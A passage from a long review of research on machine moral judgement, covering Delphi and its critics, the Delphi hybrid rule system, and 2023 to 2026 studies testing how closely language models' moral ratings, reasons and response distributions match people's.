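Visitors to the website soon found worse answers. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, it was fairly easy to get racist, sexist or pro-genocidal answers out of Delphi. Other answers were merely inconsistent. Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children "reasonable", $15,000 and $15 million both okay, and only $15 billion "wasteful". In another example, from Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?*, becoming a robot was "bad" but becoming a cyborg was "acceptable".

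The institute added a disclaimer within days. Soon afterwards it made visitors tick three boxes accepting terms and conditions before asking anything. The site stayed popular and, according to the revised preprint, has received more than four million queries.

Jiang and colleagues also selected 78,131 of those queries as training data, including about 13,000 on gender and 16,000 on race. At least three annotators saw each query with Delphi's answer and corrected the answer if they thought it was wrong. The researchers then trained a new version, Delphi+, on these corrections and the Norm Bank. Showing annotators the existing answer is an easy way to collect corrections, but it may have led some of them to accept answers they would not have given themselves.

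To measure the improvement, the researchers combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi got 1.3% of them wrong (about 105), and Delphi+ got 0.7% wrong. The original model erred most often on social and economic groups such as poor and homeless people, at about 6%, and made no errors on groups defined by gender or sexual orientation. These rates are low, but the statements are much milder than what people typed into the website, so the rates are a weak guide to how often a determined visitor could still get an offensive answer.

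When the researchers changed the statements to say that poor people *should* have the right to own property, Delphi's error rate fell sharply, to 0.2%. Some of the errors may therefore have reflected how the world treats poor people rather than how Delphi's annotators thought it should treat them.

Delphi also misjudged some customs outside the United States, which is unsurprising given that its annotators were mainly educated white Americans. It correctly predicted that a greeting kiss on the cheek is normal in France and rude in Vietnam. But it called eating with the left hand in India normal, although many people there find it offensive.

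### When a description becomes a prescription

Better data could fix many of these errors, but in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat and colleagues (2021) object to the project itself. They argue that Jiang and colleagues used a crowd's judgements about situations to train a model "to output moral prescriptions".

When a crowdworker labels an act "rude", the dataset records her opinion, which is a descriptive fact about her. The researchers combine many such opinions to train Delphi. If Delphi's output then labels a stranger's act "rude", he receives the opinions of some American crowdworkers as a ruling on his conduct, without learning who held them or how many disagreed.

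The value of Delphi's ruling depends on how reliably the crowd judges right and wrong. Talat and colleagues, in a passage quoted in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), point out that the average judgement often reflects the majority or the status quo and "is not inherently correct". They also argue that morality is too complex and open-ended for a machine to learn, and that we cannot hold a model accountable for its decisions as we do a person.

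Delphi's design makes the objection stronger than it needed to be. Its training examples include questions about what the user should do, and its possible answers include "you should" and "you shouldn't". The output could easily have been phrased as "most of our annotators would call this rude". According to Carnegie Council, the institute also at first billed Delphi as a "moral machine", which doesn't suggest that it reports people's opinions.

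#### The researchers' reply

Jiang and colleagues say they are only trying to describe people's moral common sense. They released the Norm Bank without endorsing the judgements in it, and in the 2025 paper they add that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's everyday decisions. They also argue that the main alternative, giving a machine a few general principles to follow, is worse, because researchers would have to choose the principles and so would impose their own values on everyone who used the machine.

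The Delphi researchers base their approach on the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal that a philosopher could collect many people's judgements of particular cases, look for common patterns and state them as principles. They think this procedure is useful whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, refining common sense may lead to them, and if not, the procedure still describes the moral views people share. The researchers accept that moving from such a description to what anyone ought to do takes further argument, which they don't attempt.

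Rawls only partly supports this approach. His 1951 procedure relied on the considered judgements of people he counted as competent judges, a stricter standard than a crowdworker's quick label. By 1971 he also argued that ethics has to "work from both ends", with general principles of justice and common judgements correcting each other. Jiang and colleagues agree, because a crowd's shared prejudices will otherwise end up in the model.

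The 2025 paper responds to the claim that machines can't learn morality at all by citing evidence from law, anthropology and psychology that moral systems have important similarities across societies. This is a fair response, but it doesn't solve the problem of relying on average judgements, since a judgement that many societies share can still be wrong.

#### Adding rules

Jiang and colleagues built a hybrid system around Delphi to show how principles could correct the crowd's judgements. It first rewords the user's description in several ways and splits it into parts, so that "shooting a bear to save your child" yields "shooting a bear" and "save your child". Delphi judges each version and each part. Another language model, COMET, infers likely causes and effects of the act, and the system checks these for words related to ten moral principles, such as not killing and not deceiving. The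 principles come from the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of the morality that thoughtful people use every day.

The system now has a collection of verdicts, some from Delphi and some from the rules, and they may conflict. It chooses which ones to keep by maximising

Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − xᵢ − xⱼ.

Here xᵢ is 1 if the system keeps verdict i and 0 if it drops it, and wᵢ is the verdict's weight. The second sum runs over conflicting pairs, and xᵢⱼ can be 1 only if the system drops at least one of the two. Delphi's verdicts on the whole act and its rewordings have weight 3, while its verdicts on the act's parts and the verdicts from the rules have weight 1. The final answer is the majority view among the remaining verdicts.

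Suppose Delphi labels an act acceptable in the original wording and two rewordings, but one rule against killing conflicts with all three verdicts.

| What the system does | Weight kept | Conflicts removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Drops the rule | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Drops Delphi's three verdicts | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Dropping the rule gives the highest total, so the act comes out as acceptable. The rules count towards the total, but Delphi's own verdicts can outweigh them. The rules work best when Delphi's verdicts are inconsistent. Suppose Delphi rates "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral but rates two rewordings of it as wrong, and two rule-based verdicts also rate it as wrong. Dropping the neutral verdict then gives a total of 12, compared with 11 for keeping everything.

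The hybrid was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than Delphi on a set of difficult queries from the website and 2.0 points less accurate on the Norm Bank. It also makes errors easier to trace, since a user can see which verdicts the system kept. But the answer counted as correct in the difficult set was again a majority vote, this time among five annotators. The experiment therefore shows that rules can help predict what a crowd will say, but not that they can correct a crowd that is wrong, because the scoring would have counted any such correction as an error.

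The human rights test comes closer to answering Talat and colleagues. In it, the researchers assumed that every group should have every right, and counted any disagreement as bias, whatever a crowd might have said. They chose this moral standard themselves, and it seems a good one. But they had preferred the crowd because they wanted to avoid imposing values, and choosing their own standard means that they can't.

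The reply works for Delphi as a research tool, but not for Delphi as the public encountered it. Predicting that annotators will call an act rude wrongs nobody, provided the answer is labelled as a prediction of their judgement. The most notorious answers don't count much against this use of crowds either, because almost no annotator would approve of genocide, so the model had failed to predict their judgements. Cases in which Delphi accurately reproduces a prejudice are harder, because neither more accurate prediction nor rules that the majority can outvote would help.

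### Matching verdicts and moral competence

More recently, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) argued in *Discerning What Matters* that accuracy scores like Delphi's do not show moral competence. They use arithmetic as a comparison. Many people believe that dividing a number always makes it smaller, so a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would repeat this mistake, and nobody would call it good at arithmetic. They name Delphi as the moral equivalent, a system that models common intuitions well but lacks the competence to reason about them. They also cite an experiment in which researchers reversed language models' verdicts by rewording scenarios without changing anything morally relevant.

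The analogy is a strong objection to treating Delphi's score as a measure of moral wisdom. It is not an objection to descriptive prediction, which should reproduce people's mistakes. Reasonable people also disagree about many moral questions, so it is harder to say what a competent system should output than it is in arithmetic, where answers can be checked.

Most researchers have nonetheless tested moral competence by checking verdicts. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. In all but one, researchers asked the models for verdicts, and in 52 they compared the verdicts with a reference standard, such as crowd or expert judgements. Only 10 papers assessed whether a verdict was reasonable even if it differed from the reference answer. In 33, about half, researchers asked the models for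 justifications.

Almost all the papers also used scenarios in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant details. Snoswell and colleagues found only one that made a model extract those details from a raw stream of information, and three that tested whether a model could tell that it needed to know more. The clearest of the three used *ClarifyDelphi*, a system that builds on Delphi.

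Both gaps matter for a chatbot. The user might describe the concert, the weather and a row with her sister before mentioning that her friend had nobody else to help him move. If the system needs a summary such as "breaking a promise to help a friend move", she has to do the hardest part herself, which is picking out the details that matter. She may also not have said whether she warned him in advance, and a sensible adviser would ask.

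Kilov and colleagues tested these abilities in two experiments. In the first, six language models and a group of ordinary people responded to 12 vignettes from earlier research. They listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and identified missing information. Then 590 other people compared the responses in pairs. The models did as well as the human group or better on every task, even though the researchers had picked the best human response to each vignette. GPT-4o did best, beating the human responses on four of the five tasks. Its coefficient for identifying relevant features was 0.33 on a log-odds scale with the human responses at 0, so a judge would prefer its response to the human one about 58% of the time. Four of the models were also better than people at identifying missing information.

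For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new scenarios that mixed morally relevant features with irrelevant details. Several models did significantly worse than people at finding the relevant features. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a summary from the research group behind the study, gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's coefficient as −0.35, down from 0.14 in the first experiment. If the human responses were again the baseline, its chance of winning a comparison fell from about 53% to 41%.

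The drop is noticeable but not drastic, and several things could have caused it. The first set of vignettes came from published datasets, so they may have been in the models' training data. The new scenarios were both unfamiliar and cluttered, and comparing the two experiments can't fully separate these effects. The models are also from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

In at least the first experiment, the researchers tested for missing information by explicitly asking each model what other information would be useful. A model that answers well may still give the user an immediate verdict without that prompt, which further limits the test.

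The scoring also conflicts with the study's own aim. Kilov and colleagues reject agreement with popular verdicts as a measure of competence, but they measure competence by asking members of the public which response is better. People may be better at judging whether a response has overlooked something than whether an act was wrong, since an omission is easy to see when another response mentions the missing point. They may also prefer the more fluent response, which would favour the language models. The second result is therefore more convincing than the first, because several models lost despite any advantage from fluency.

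The weakness also matters for prediction. A chatbot that overlooks that the friend had nobody else to help him will probably underestimate how much he blames her. A benchmark that always states the decisive fact in a single line would not reveal this weakness.

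## GPT models and the average human rating

Most tests of general language models give the decisive facts in a line or two, and on these tests the models' moral ratings have come close to people's average ratings. Psychologists and computer scientists have argued since 2023 about how much this agreement shows.

*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 short scenarios with human ratings. The scenarios came from five earlier psychology papers and included yelling at a server, stealing a parking space and saving someone from an oncoming car. On a scale from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral), the model's ratings correlated with the human averages at r = 0.95. The researchers had doubted that a language model could do this.

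Before asking GPT-3.5 to rate a scenario, the researchers showed it 16 others with their ratings, a technique known as few-shot prompting. It works because a language model continues whatever text it receives. If a list pairs "returned a lost wallet" with 3.1 and "kicked a sleeping dog" with −3.3, and ends with a new act, the most likely continuation is a number on the same scale. The examples also show how extreme people's average ratings tend to be, which helps the model choose between −1 and −3 for a rude remark. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel doesn't give it rated examples like these.

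Dillion and colleagues checked that the model hadn't memorised the scenarios. For one of the five datasets they could also split the raters by gender and age, and the correlation stayed above 0.93 in every group. GPT-3.5 did better than Delphi, which reverses the ranking that Jiang and colleagues reported. This comparison was uneven too, since GPT-3.5 had just been given rated examples on the same scale.

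The mismatches tended to involve competing loyalties. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 didn't. It also judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. The researchers suggested that moral judgements may be unusually easy to predict because they depend heavily on features that are obvious in a short text, such as an intentional agent, damage and a vulnerable victim. They called their result "just one anecdote" and recommended language models mainly for trying out ideas and survey questions before collecting human data.

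### High correlations and wrong ratings

Grizzard and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *ChatGPT does not replicate human moral judgments*. They found that a model's moral ratings can be more extreme than people's, and argued that researchers should not judge agreement by correlation alone.

Both results can be true, because correlation doesn't measure whether the values themselves match. For example, in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) collected new human ratings for 30 of the 464 scenarios and published the average for each, alongside the ratings of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The two sets correlate at 0.99, but the model's mean absolute error, calculated from the published averages, is 0.89 points. Its rating is more extreme than people's in 29 of the 30 scenarios.

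| Act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Lashing a pony with a whip for breaking loose | −1.96 | −3.58 |
| Copying a classmate's answers in a final exam | −2.24 | −3.80 |
| Leaving children in a car for two hours on a hot day | −3.35 | −3.90 |
| Always paying off debts before buying things for oneself | 2.56 | 3.70 |
| Caring for a sick sister's five children for a year | 3.40 | 3.89 |

People's ratings of whipping the pony and leaving the children in the car differ by 1.39 points. The model's differ by only 0.32, because its rating of whipping the pony is already so close to the end of the scale that there is little room for a more extreme one.

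The correlation stays high because nearly all of it comes from telling good acts from bad ones. None of the 30 scenarios has a human average between −1.96 and 2.40. A rule that gave 3 to every good act and −3 to every bad one would also correlate with these averages at 0.99. The full set of 464 scenarios includes milder acts, so a correlation of 0.95 on it probably requires more than separating good acts from bad ones. But it is still weak evidence that a model can tell how much worse people find one bad act than another.

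### Thirty rewordings

Schröder and colleagues argue that a language model learns from strings of words, so it should do well on new text that resembles its training text but won't necessarily do well on new meanings. To test this, they changed a few words in each of the 30 scenarios so that the meaning was very different. For example, a man who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" in the original scenario did it "to shave him" in the altered one.

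Each of 374 American participants was randomly assigned to rate either the originals or the altered versions. The models received the same instructions, along with some rated examples, and gave each rating ten times. One pair concerned a campaign to release prisoners.

| | Wrongfully convicted | Rightfully convicted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.60 | −1.35 | −3.95 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.86 | 3.81 | −0.05 |
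| Model's absolute error | 1.26 | 5.16 | |

People thought it good to campaign for the release of innocent prisoners, as in the original sentence, and on average somewhat bad to campaign for the release of guilty ones, as in the altered version. GPT-4o-mini rated the two campaigns almost equally good. It exaggerated people's approval of the first, as it usually does, and rated the second as good even though people on average disapproved.

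Human disagreement can't account for the model's error of more than five points. The ratings of the second campaign had a standard deviation of 2.93 points, which is large on this scale, and some people may sincerely favour releasing guilty prisoners. But if about half of the 374 participants rated the campaign, their average is accurate to within about 0.4 points.

Over all 30 pairs, people's ratings changed by 2.20 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. People's average rating switched between good and bad in eight pairs, while the model's never did. For example, the model gave −3.90 to running on the course during a marathon in order to win, slightly worse than its rating for taking a shortcut to win. The correlation between its ratings and people's fell from 0.99 to 0.53.

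Part of that fall in correlation is expected. Most of the altered acts have human averages near the middle of the scale, so separating good from bad no longer guarantees a high correlation. Absolute error doesn't have this problem, and it also rose, from 0.89 to 2.78 points, as calculated from the published averages.

Other models did a little better. The ratings of Llama-3.1, an open model from Meta, moved by 1.18 points and had a correlation of 0.64 with people's on the altered scenarios. CENTAUR is a version of Llama further trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments to predict people's behaviour in new ones. Its ratings moved by 1.25 points and had a correlation of 0.61 with people's, so the extra training made almost no difference here. Schröder and colleagues conclude that psychologists should not use language models as participants, and should check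 them against human data in every new application.

Many of the altered scenarios are silly. For example, Person X rescues a tree from an injured kitten, closes a lift door before an elderly mosquito can get in, and offers to help a neighbour paint his dog. The instructions warned everyone that odd words and behaviour were not errors, but it is still hard to know what a moral rating of such a scenario measures.

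### The 2026 reply

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) made this complaint and tested it in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*. They took 72 of the original scenarios and wrote a new version of each, varying how much help or harm the act caused, how vulnerable the person affected was and whether the agent meant it. They intended the new versions to describe situations that make sense. The human ratings came from a sample of 727 people, representative of the United States in age, gender and ethnicity. The prompts contained no rated examples this time.

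The typical error in the table is the square root of the mean squared error, in points on the −4 to 4 scale. It gives large errors more weight than mean absolute error does.

| Model | r, original scenarios | r, new scenarios | Typical error, original | Typical error, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
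| Qwen-3-32B | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The correlations fell only slightly on the new scenarios. Averaged over the four models, the absolute error rose by 0.08 points, which is not statistically significant. This is good evidence that the models can do more than repeat familiar items. GPT-4o-mini also did well on the new scenarios, although it had done very badly on the altered prisoners.

The results on the new scenarios are less of an answer to Grizzard and colleagues. GPT-5's ratings correlate with the average human rating as well as those of Qwen-3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but GPT-5's typical error is about a third larger than Qwen's. Dillion and colleagues note that GPT-5's ratings were not systematically too high or too low, and suggest that newer models may be closer to people than older ones. But a model that exaggerates at both ends of the scale can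 also show no overall bias, because its errors on good acts cancel its errors on bad ones. Dillion and colleagues are right to warn against reading too much into small gaps, since the averages of two random halves of their human raters differed by 0.23 points, but GPT-5's typical error is much larger, at about one point.

#### Did the altered scenarios confuse people?

Dillion and colleagues also asked people how confusing they found each scenario. Schröder's altered scenarios averaged 2.70, compared with 1.45 for the originals and 1.58 for Dillion's own new scenarios. If participants used the same scale as the models, from 1 (perfectly clear) to 7 (extremely confusing), even the altered scenarios were fairly clear on average, though some must have been much more confusing than others. People also disagreed more about the altered scenarios. Their ratings had a standard deviation of 1.66 points,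 compared with 1.30 for the originals.

The models made larger errors on scenarios that confused people more, and on those that people disagreed about more. The researchers therefore asked how much of the models' difficulty with the altered scenarios would remain after controlling for confusion and disagreement.

| What the analysis controls for | Extra error on altered scenarios | 95% confidence interval |
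|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.08 | 0.69 to 1.47 |
| Confusion | 0.63 | 0.06 to 1.20 |
| Confusion and human disagreement | 0.44 | −0.21 to 1.08 |

Controlling for confusion alone reduces the gap by about 40%, but the remaining gap is still statistically significant. It loses significance only when both controls are included. The best estimate is then 0.44 points, with an interval that runs from a small advantage for the altered scenarios to the full original gap. With only 30 pairs, the data can't show whether the gap has disappeared.

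Controlling for disagreement is also debatable. Dillion and colleagues justify it partly on the grounds that the average is a less precise target when people disagree. This is true, but the difference of 0.23 points between halves of the sample suggests that imprecision is a minor problem. People also disagree because some questions are contested, and a model that does worse on those questions has a real weakness. Controlling for disagreement hides some of that weakness as well as removing noise, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the two.

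Some of Schröder's altered sentences are also clear. People rated setting traps to kill rats 1.24 on average, while GPT-4o-mini rated it −1.59. They rated cutting off the elder's beard to shave him 0.48 on average, while the model rated it −3.82. Confusion doesn't explain these errors well, or the one about the prisoners.

The two teams may be measuring different abilities. Most of Dillion's new scenarios presumably read like ordinary descriptions of ordinary acts, and the models judge those much as people do. Schröder and colleagues changed the important word in a familiar scenario and kept nearly all the others, which is closer to a trick question. The meaning of a real account can also depend on one word. "I did tell him I wasn't coming" and "I didn't tell him I wasn't coming" describe quite different offences.

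It is also unclear how much newer models share this weakness. The gap of 1.08 is an average over four models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, so the gap for the newer ones could be much smaller. Testing current models on clear sentences that each differ from a familiar sentence by one decisive word would give better evidence than either study does.

#### Confidence

Dillion and colleagues tested whether GPT models' confidence indicates when their predictions are likely to be wrong. They asked three models to rate their confidence from 1 to 7 and compared the answers with how far each moral rating was from the human average. GPT-5's confidence was unrelated to the size of its errors (r = −0.02). GPT-3.5 made slightly smaller errors when it was more confident, and GPT-4o-mini made slightly larger ones.

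The researchers didn't ask quite the right question, though. They asked for the model's own moral rating of the scenario and then for its confidence in that rating. Someone can be sure that an act is wrong while knowing that many people approve of it. A model might do better if asked how confident it is that its rating matches the average American's.

GPT-5 tended to be less confident where people disagreed more (r = −0.44). It was also good at predicting which scenarios people would find confusing (r = 0.81, compared with 0.31 for GPT-3.5). A chatbot with this ability could notice that a user's account is unclear and ask about it before giving a verdict. The study later tests predictions of the full distribution of responses, of answers in 32 countries, and of individuals' answers through persona prompting.

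### Different reasons for the same verdict

Even where the ratings match, the model and the people may object to different things. If a chatbot helps a user apologise for being inconsiderate when her friend is angry that she broke her word, he may feel that she has missed the point.

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared people's and language models' reasons as well as their verdicts. It used 500 items from ETHICS, one of the datasets behind Delphi. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each item and, for three of the five kinds of item, also chose their reasons from a fixed list. Seven language models did the same.

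Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict on 88% to 89% of items, about the same rate at which the annotators agreed with one another. Agreement on reasons was lower. Where annotators could choose several moral principles, the researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of principles both parties chose by the number at least one of them chose. If one person picks harm and promise-keeping and another picks harm and respect, the overlap is 1/3. For reasons that allowed only one choice, the researchers used the share of identical choices.

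| Reasons compared | Two annotators | Annotator and model | Two leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind everyday wrongs | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Principles in cases of duty and excuse | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| What is wrong with an excuse | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Why someone does or doesn't deserve something | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

The overlap between the models' reasons and people's is 0.24, which Machidon and colleagues stress is low. The overlap between two human annotators' reasons is only slightly higher, at 0.27. The more unusual result is how similar the leading models are to one another.

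The models' consistent leanings are better evidence of a real difference. In the cases about excuses, annotators most often called an excuse irrelevant to the duty, while the three leading models called something morally wrong in 57% of their answers. In one item, a driver refuses to pay cash at a toll booth because he stole the car. The annotators and models all rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant, since stealing the car doesn't affect whether he owes the toll. All the models marked it as morally wrong, which is true of the theft but doesn't explain why the excuse fails.

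In the same cases, annotators chose keeping promises more often than any other principle (26.9% of their choices). The models chose it much less and put more weight on harm, respect and justice. In everyday cases, too, the leading models were more likely than annotators to cite a lack of respect (25.7% of choices against 18.4%) and less likely to mention promises or honesty. So a chatbot might well predict that the friend will be angry about the missed move but misidentify why.

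Five annotators, all from a broadly Central European background, are a small sample for drawing conclusions about people in general. The reasons a model chooses also may not be what led to its verdict, because it may produce a plausible justification separately, as people sometimes do. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing something in the prompt and seeing whether the verdict changes.

### Edits and distractions

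A verdict based on what happened should not depend on how the events are presented. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* tests this with posts from r/AmItheAsshole. Gemini, a Google model, rewrote each post in several ways, and four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) judged the results, giving 129,156 verdicts. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict.

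Small edits to a post, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. That is about what chance would produce, since the models' verdicts changed in 4% to 13% of cases when they were given the same post again. Changing the point of view altered 24.3%. These versions were either third-person accounts of "the main person" or first-person accounts without the forum's jargon. Verdicts that nobody was at fault were the most likely to change.

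The models may have been treating the narration as evidence. When someone tells a story that makes her look bad, a reader can reasonably infer something from her tone and from what she chose to include, and a neutral third-person version removes some of this evidence. The figure of 24.3% shows that a model's accuracy on forum posts may not carry over to the same events told another way. It doesn't by itself show that the models fail to predict people, because human readers might change their verdicts too.

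How the researchers asked for the verdict mattered even more. They took 1,200 of the posts and rewritten versions and varied only the request, for example by moving the instructions or asking for the explanation before the verdict. Pairs of structured prompts produced the same verdict 67.6% of the time. When the comparison included a prompt with no instructions, only 35.7% of cases received the same verdict every time. These figures probably overstate the problem for everyday use. The sample contained equal numbers of the four main verdicts, which gave it a larger share of difficult cases than the forum normally has. Another model also had to convert the free-form answers into labels, a task on which two human annotators agreed only 66.1% of the time. Even so, the results are a reason to be more cautious about an accuracy figure based on a single prompt.

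Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, added material irrelevant to the case. They assembled 60 distractors, half of them very short stories and half pictures. The stories were pleasant (for example, a picnic), neutral (getting ready for work) or unpleasant (a foul smell). The idea comes from experiments in which smells and noise seemed to affect how kindly people behaved, though critics question whether those experiments are valid.

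One test had the models choose between two actions, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run, one of which broke a basic moral rule. In these easy cases, adding an unpleasant story reduced the probability that Llama-3.2-3B would choose the better action by more than 30 percentage points on average. But pleasant and neutral stories also made this model do worse. It is a very small model, and much of the drop may reflect difficulty with any additional text. When unpleasant stories were compared with neutral ones, the largest average drop for any of the four models was a little over 10 points.

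The researchers also tested how the models judged other people's behaviour, using 500 questions from Delphi's Norm Bank. Unpleasant stories increased the probability that Qwen3-4B would call an act wrong by over 20 percentage points, and by over 15 compared with neutral stories. The judgements of GPT-4.1, by far the most capable of the four models, did not change significantly on these questions or on 250 forum posts, though distractors had some effect when it had to choose an action. The problem therefore seems to be much smaller in larger models, but the evidence is limited because it comes from only one large model.

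A person in a foul mood may also judge others more harshly, but sharing this weakness doesn't make a model better at predicting average ratings, because the raters' different moods largely cancel out. If a user mentions a horrible train journey before asking how people would judge her sister, the journey is no reason to expect a harsher judgement.

### Inside the models

Researchers can also look for the basis for a verdict inside the model. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) asked whether models have separate machinery for moral judgements, such as judging a theft, or use the same machinery to judge a rude remark or a risky shortcut. They studied 14 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

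The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in only a few words, with one version better than the other. Some pairs were moral, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others concerned prudence, such as inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip, or etiquette, such as greeting or avoiding one's host. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and the researchers kept 227. The models had to complete sentences such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally", and the researchers measured whether the models favoured words like "right" or words like "wrong".

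The researchers then looked for the parts of the model responsible for its moral judgements. They tested attention heads, which are components that bring in information from earlier words. They ran the model on the worse phrase, but replaced one head's output with its output from the better phrase. If the model's answer became more favourable, that head contributes to the judgement. They selected ten such heads in each model using an earlier set of moral pairs, then tested those heads on the new pairs.

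The ten heads were no more important for moral judgements than for judgements of prudence, manners, taste or evidence. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on the other kinds, was 1.00 (confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07), or 0.90 without the word "morally" in the prompt. Still, on 400 scenarios from ETHICS, which the researchers hadn't written, removing the ten heads reduced the difference between the models' answers to acceptable and unacceptable behaviour by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten heads chosen at random.

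Several research teams have identified internal features in models, patterns of activity that appear on moral prompts and not on neutral ones, and labelled them moral. Liga and colleagues found that many of the features in their study mostly detected the word "morally" rather than a moral concept. In one small Llama model, the features' average activity on moral prompts fell from 0.150 to 0.007 when the researchers changed the last word to "typically". On neutral prompts, it rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when they changed the last word to "morally".

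The models could still tell the kinds of judgement apart. When asked to categorise a phrase, they gave the annotators' category the highest probability 81% to 92% of the time. This knowledge had only a small influence on their verdicts. In seven of the eight models tested, interfering with it weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2% to 11%.

None of this shows that the models judge differently from people. Psychologists have long disagreed over whether human moral judgement is a separate faculty or one use of a general ability to evaluate conduct, and the models resemble what the second view describes. But a general sense of good and bad, little influenced by the kind of wrong involved, might explain why a model condemns the stolen car when asked about the toll, and why it rates the man shaving the elder close to −4 despite a small word that should have raised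 the rating. These are guesses, because Liga and colleagues studied fairly small models completing sentences, and nobody has yet traced those errors to the heads they found.

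## Predicting disagreement and individual people

Language models match people most closely on average ratings, but even an accurate average can mislead a user. Suppose she asks how people would judge her if she told her sister's fiancé about an affair the sister had last year. If half of people rated this +3 on the scale from −4 to 4 and the other half rated it −3, the average would be 0, the rating for a morally neutral act. A chatbot that predicted this average perfectly could tell her that people wouldn't mind much either way, even though everyone would have a strong opinion and half would condemn her.

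A chatbot that predicted the split could warn her about this. But she probably cares most about which half her sister would be in, and she couldn't learn that even from a perfect prediction of the split.

### Asking a model for the whole distribution

Dillion and colleagues compared several ways of getting a response distribution from a language model. In the usual one, repeated sampling, they put the same question to the model 500 times, with some randomness in its answers, and treated the results as if they came from 500 people. Another method is to ask the model for stated proportions, which are its estimates of the share of people who would choose each point on the scale. A third is to ask for the mean and standard deviation of people's ratings and draw a bell curve with those values, cut off at the ends of the scale. A hybrid method averages the stated proportions with the bell curve.

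One way to score the result is total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

Here pₖ is the share of people who choose answer k, and qₖ is the share the model predicts. The distance is the fraction of predicted answers that would have to change to match the real ones. It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. The table applies it to the example of the sister's affair.

| | −3 | 0 | +3 | Average | TVD |
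|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0 | |
| Model that expects only neutral answers | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| Model that captures most of the split | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0 | 0.2 |
| Model that leans to one side | 70% | 0% | 30% | −1.2 | 0.2 |

For the model that captures most of the split, the differences are 10, 20 and 10 percentage points, so the distance is half their sum, or 0.2. The model that predicts only neutral answers matches the average exactly but has the largest possible distance.

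The bell curve does badly on this example. The true mean and standard deviation are 0 and 3, but a bell curve with those values peaks at 0, an answer nobody gave, and puts only about 10% of people at each of −3 and +3. Its distance from the real answers is 0.80. But most moral scenarios divide people less neatly, and the bell curve did well on the 144 scenarios that Dillion and colleagues tested. The table shows the average distances.

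| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 | Qwen-3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Stated proportions | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Hybrid | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.39 |

Repeated sampling did worst with every model. A model tends to give much the same answer each time, because its randomness comes from how it picks words and has little to do with differences between people. GPT-5 did best with stated proportions or the hybrid, but even then it put about a quarter of the answers at the wrong point on the scale. Weaker models did better when they only had to estimate a mean and a standard deviation. Qwen produced nine usable proportions for only 81 of the 144 scenarios.

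The ranking depends partly on the measure. Earth mover's distance also counts how far misplaced answers would have to move along the scale. By that measure, stated proportions did slightly worse than repeated sampling on average (1.32 against 1.22), but much better for GPT-5.

The comparison on moral scenarios also put repeated sampling at a slight disadvantage. The prompt for repeated sampling asked the model to rate the scenario and didn't mention other people, while the prompts for proportions and standard deviations asked about human participants. Some of the gap may therefore come from asking a different question.

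A chatbot may only need to know when to mention that people disagree. GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation correlated with the real ones at r = 0.53, which is useful, but a chatbot relying on them would still miss many contested questions. A longer prompt that also asked whether the ratings had two peaks did worse than asking for the mean and standard deviation alone, with an average distance over the four models of 0.44 compared with 0.33, although it should have helped with cases like the affair.

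### Family values in 32 countries

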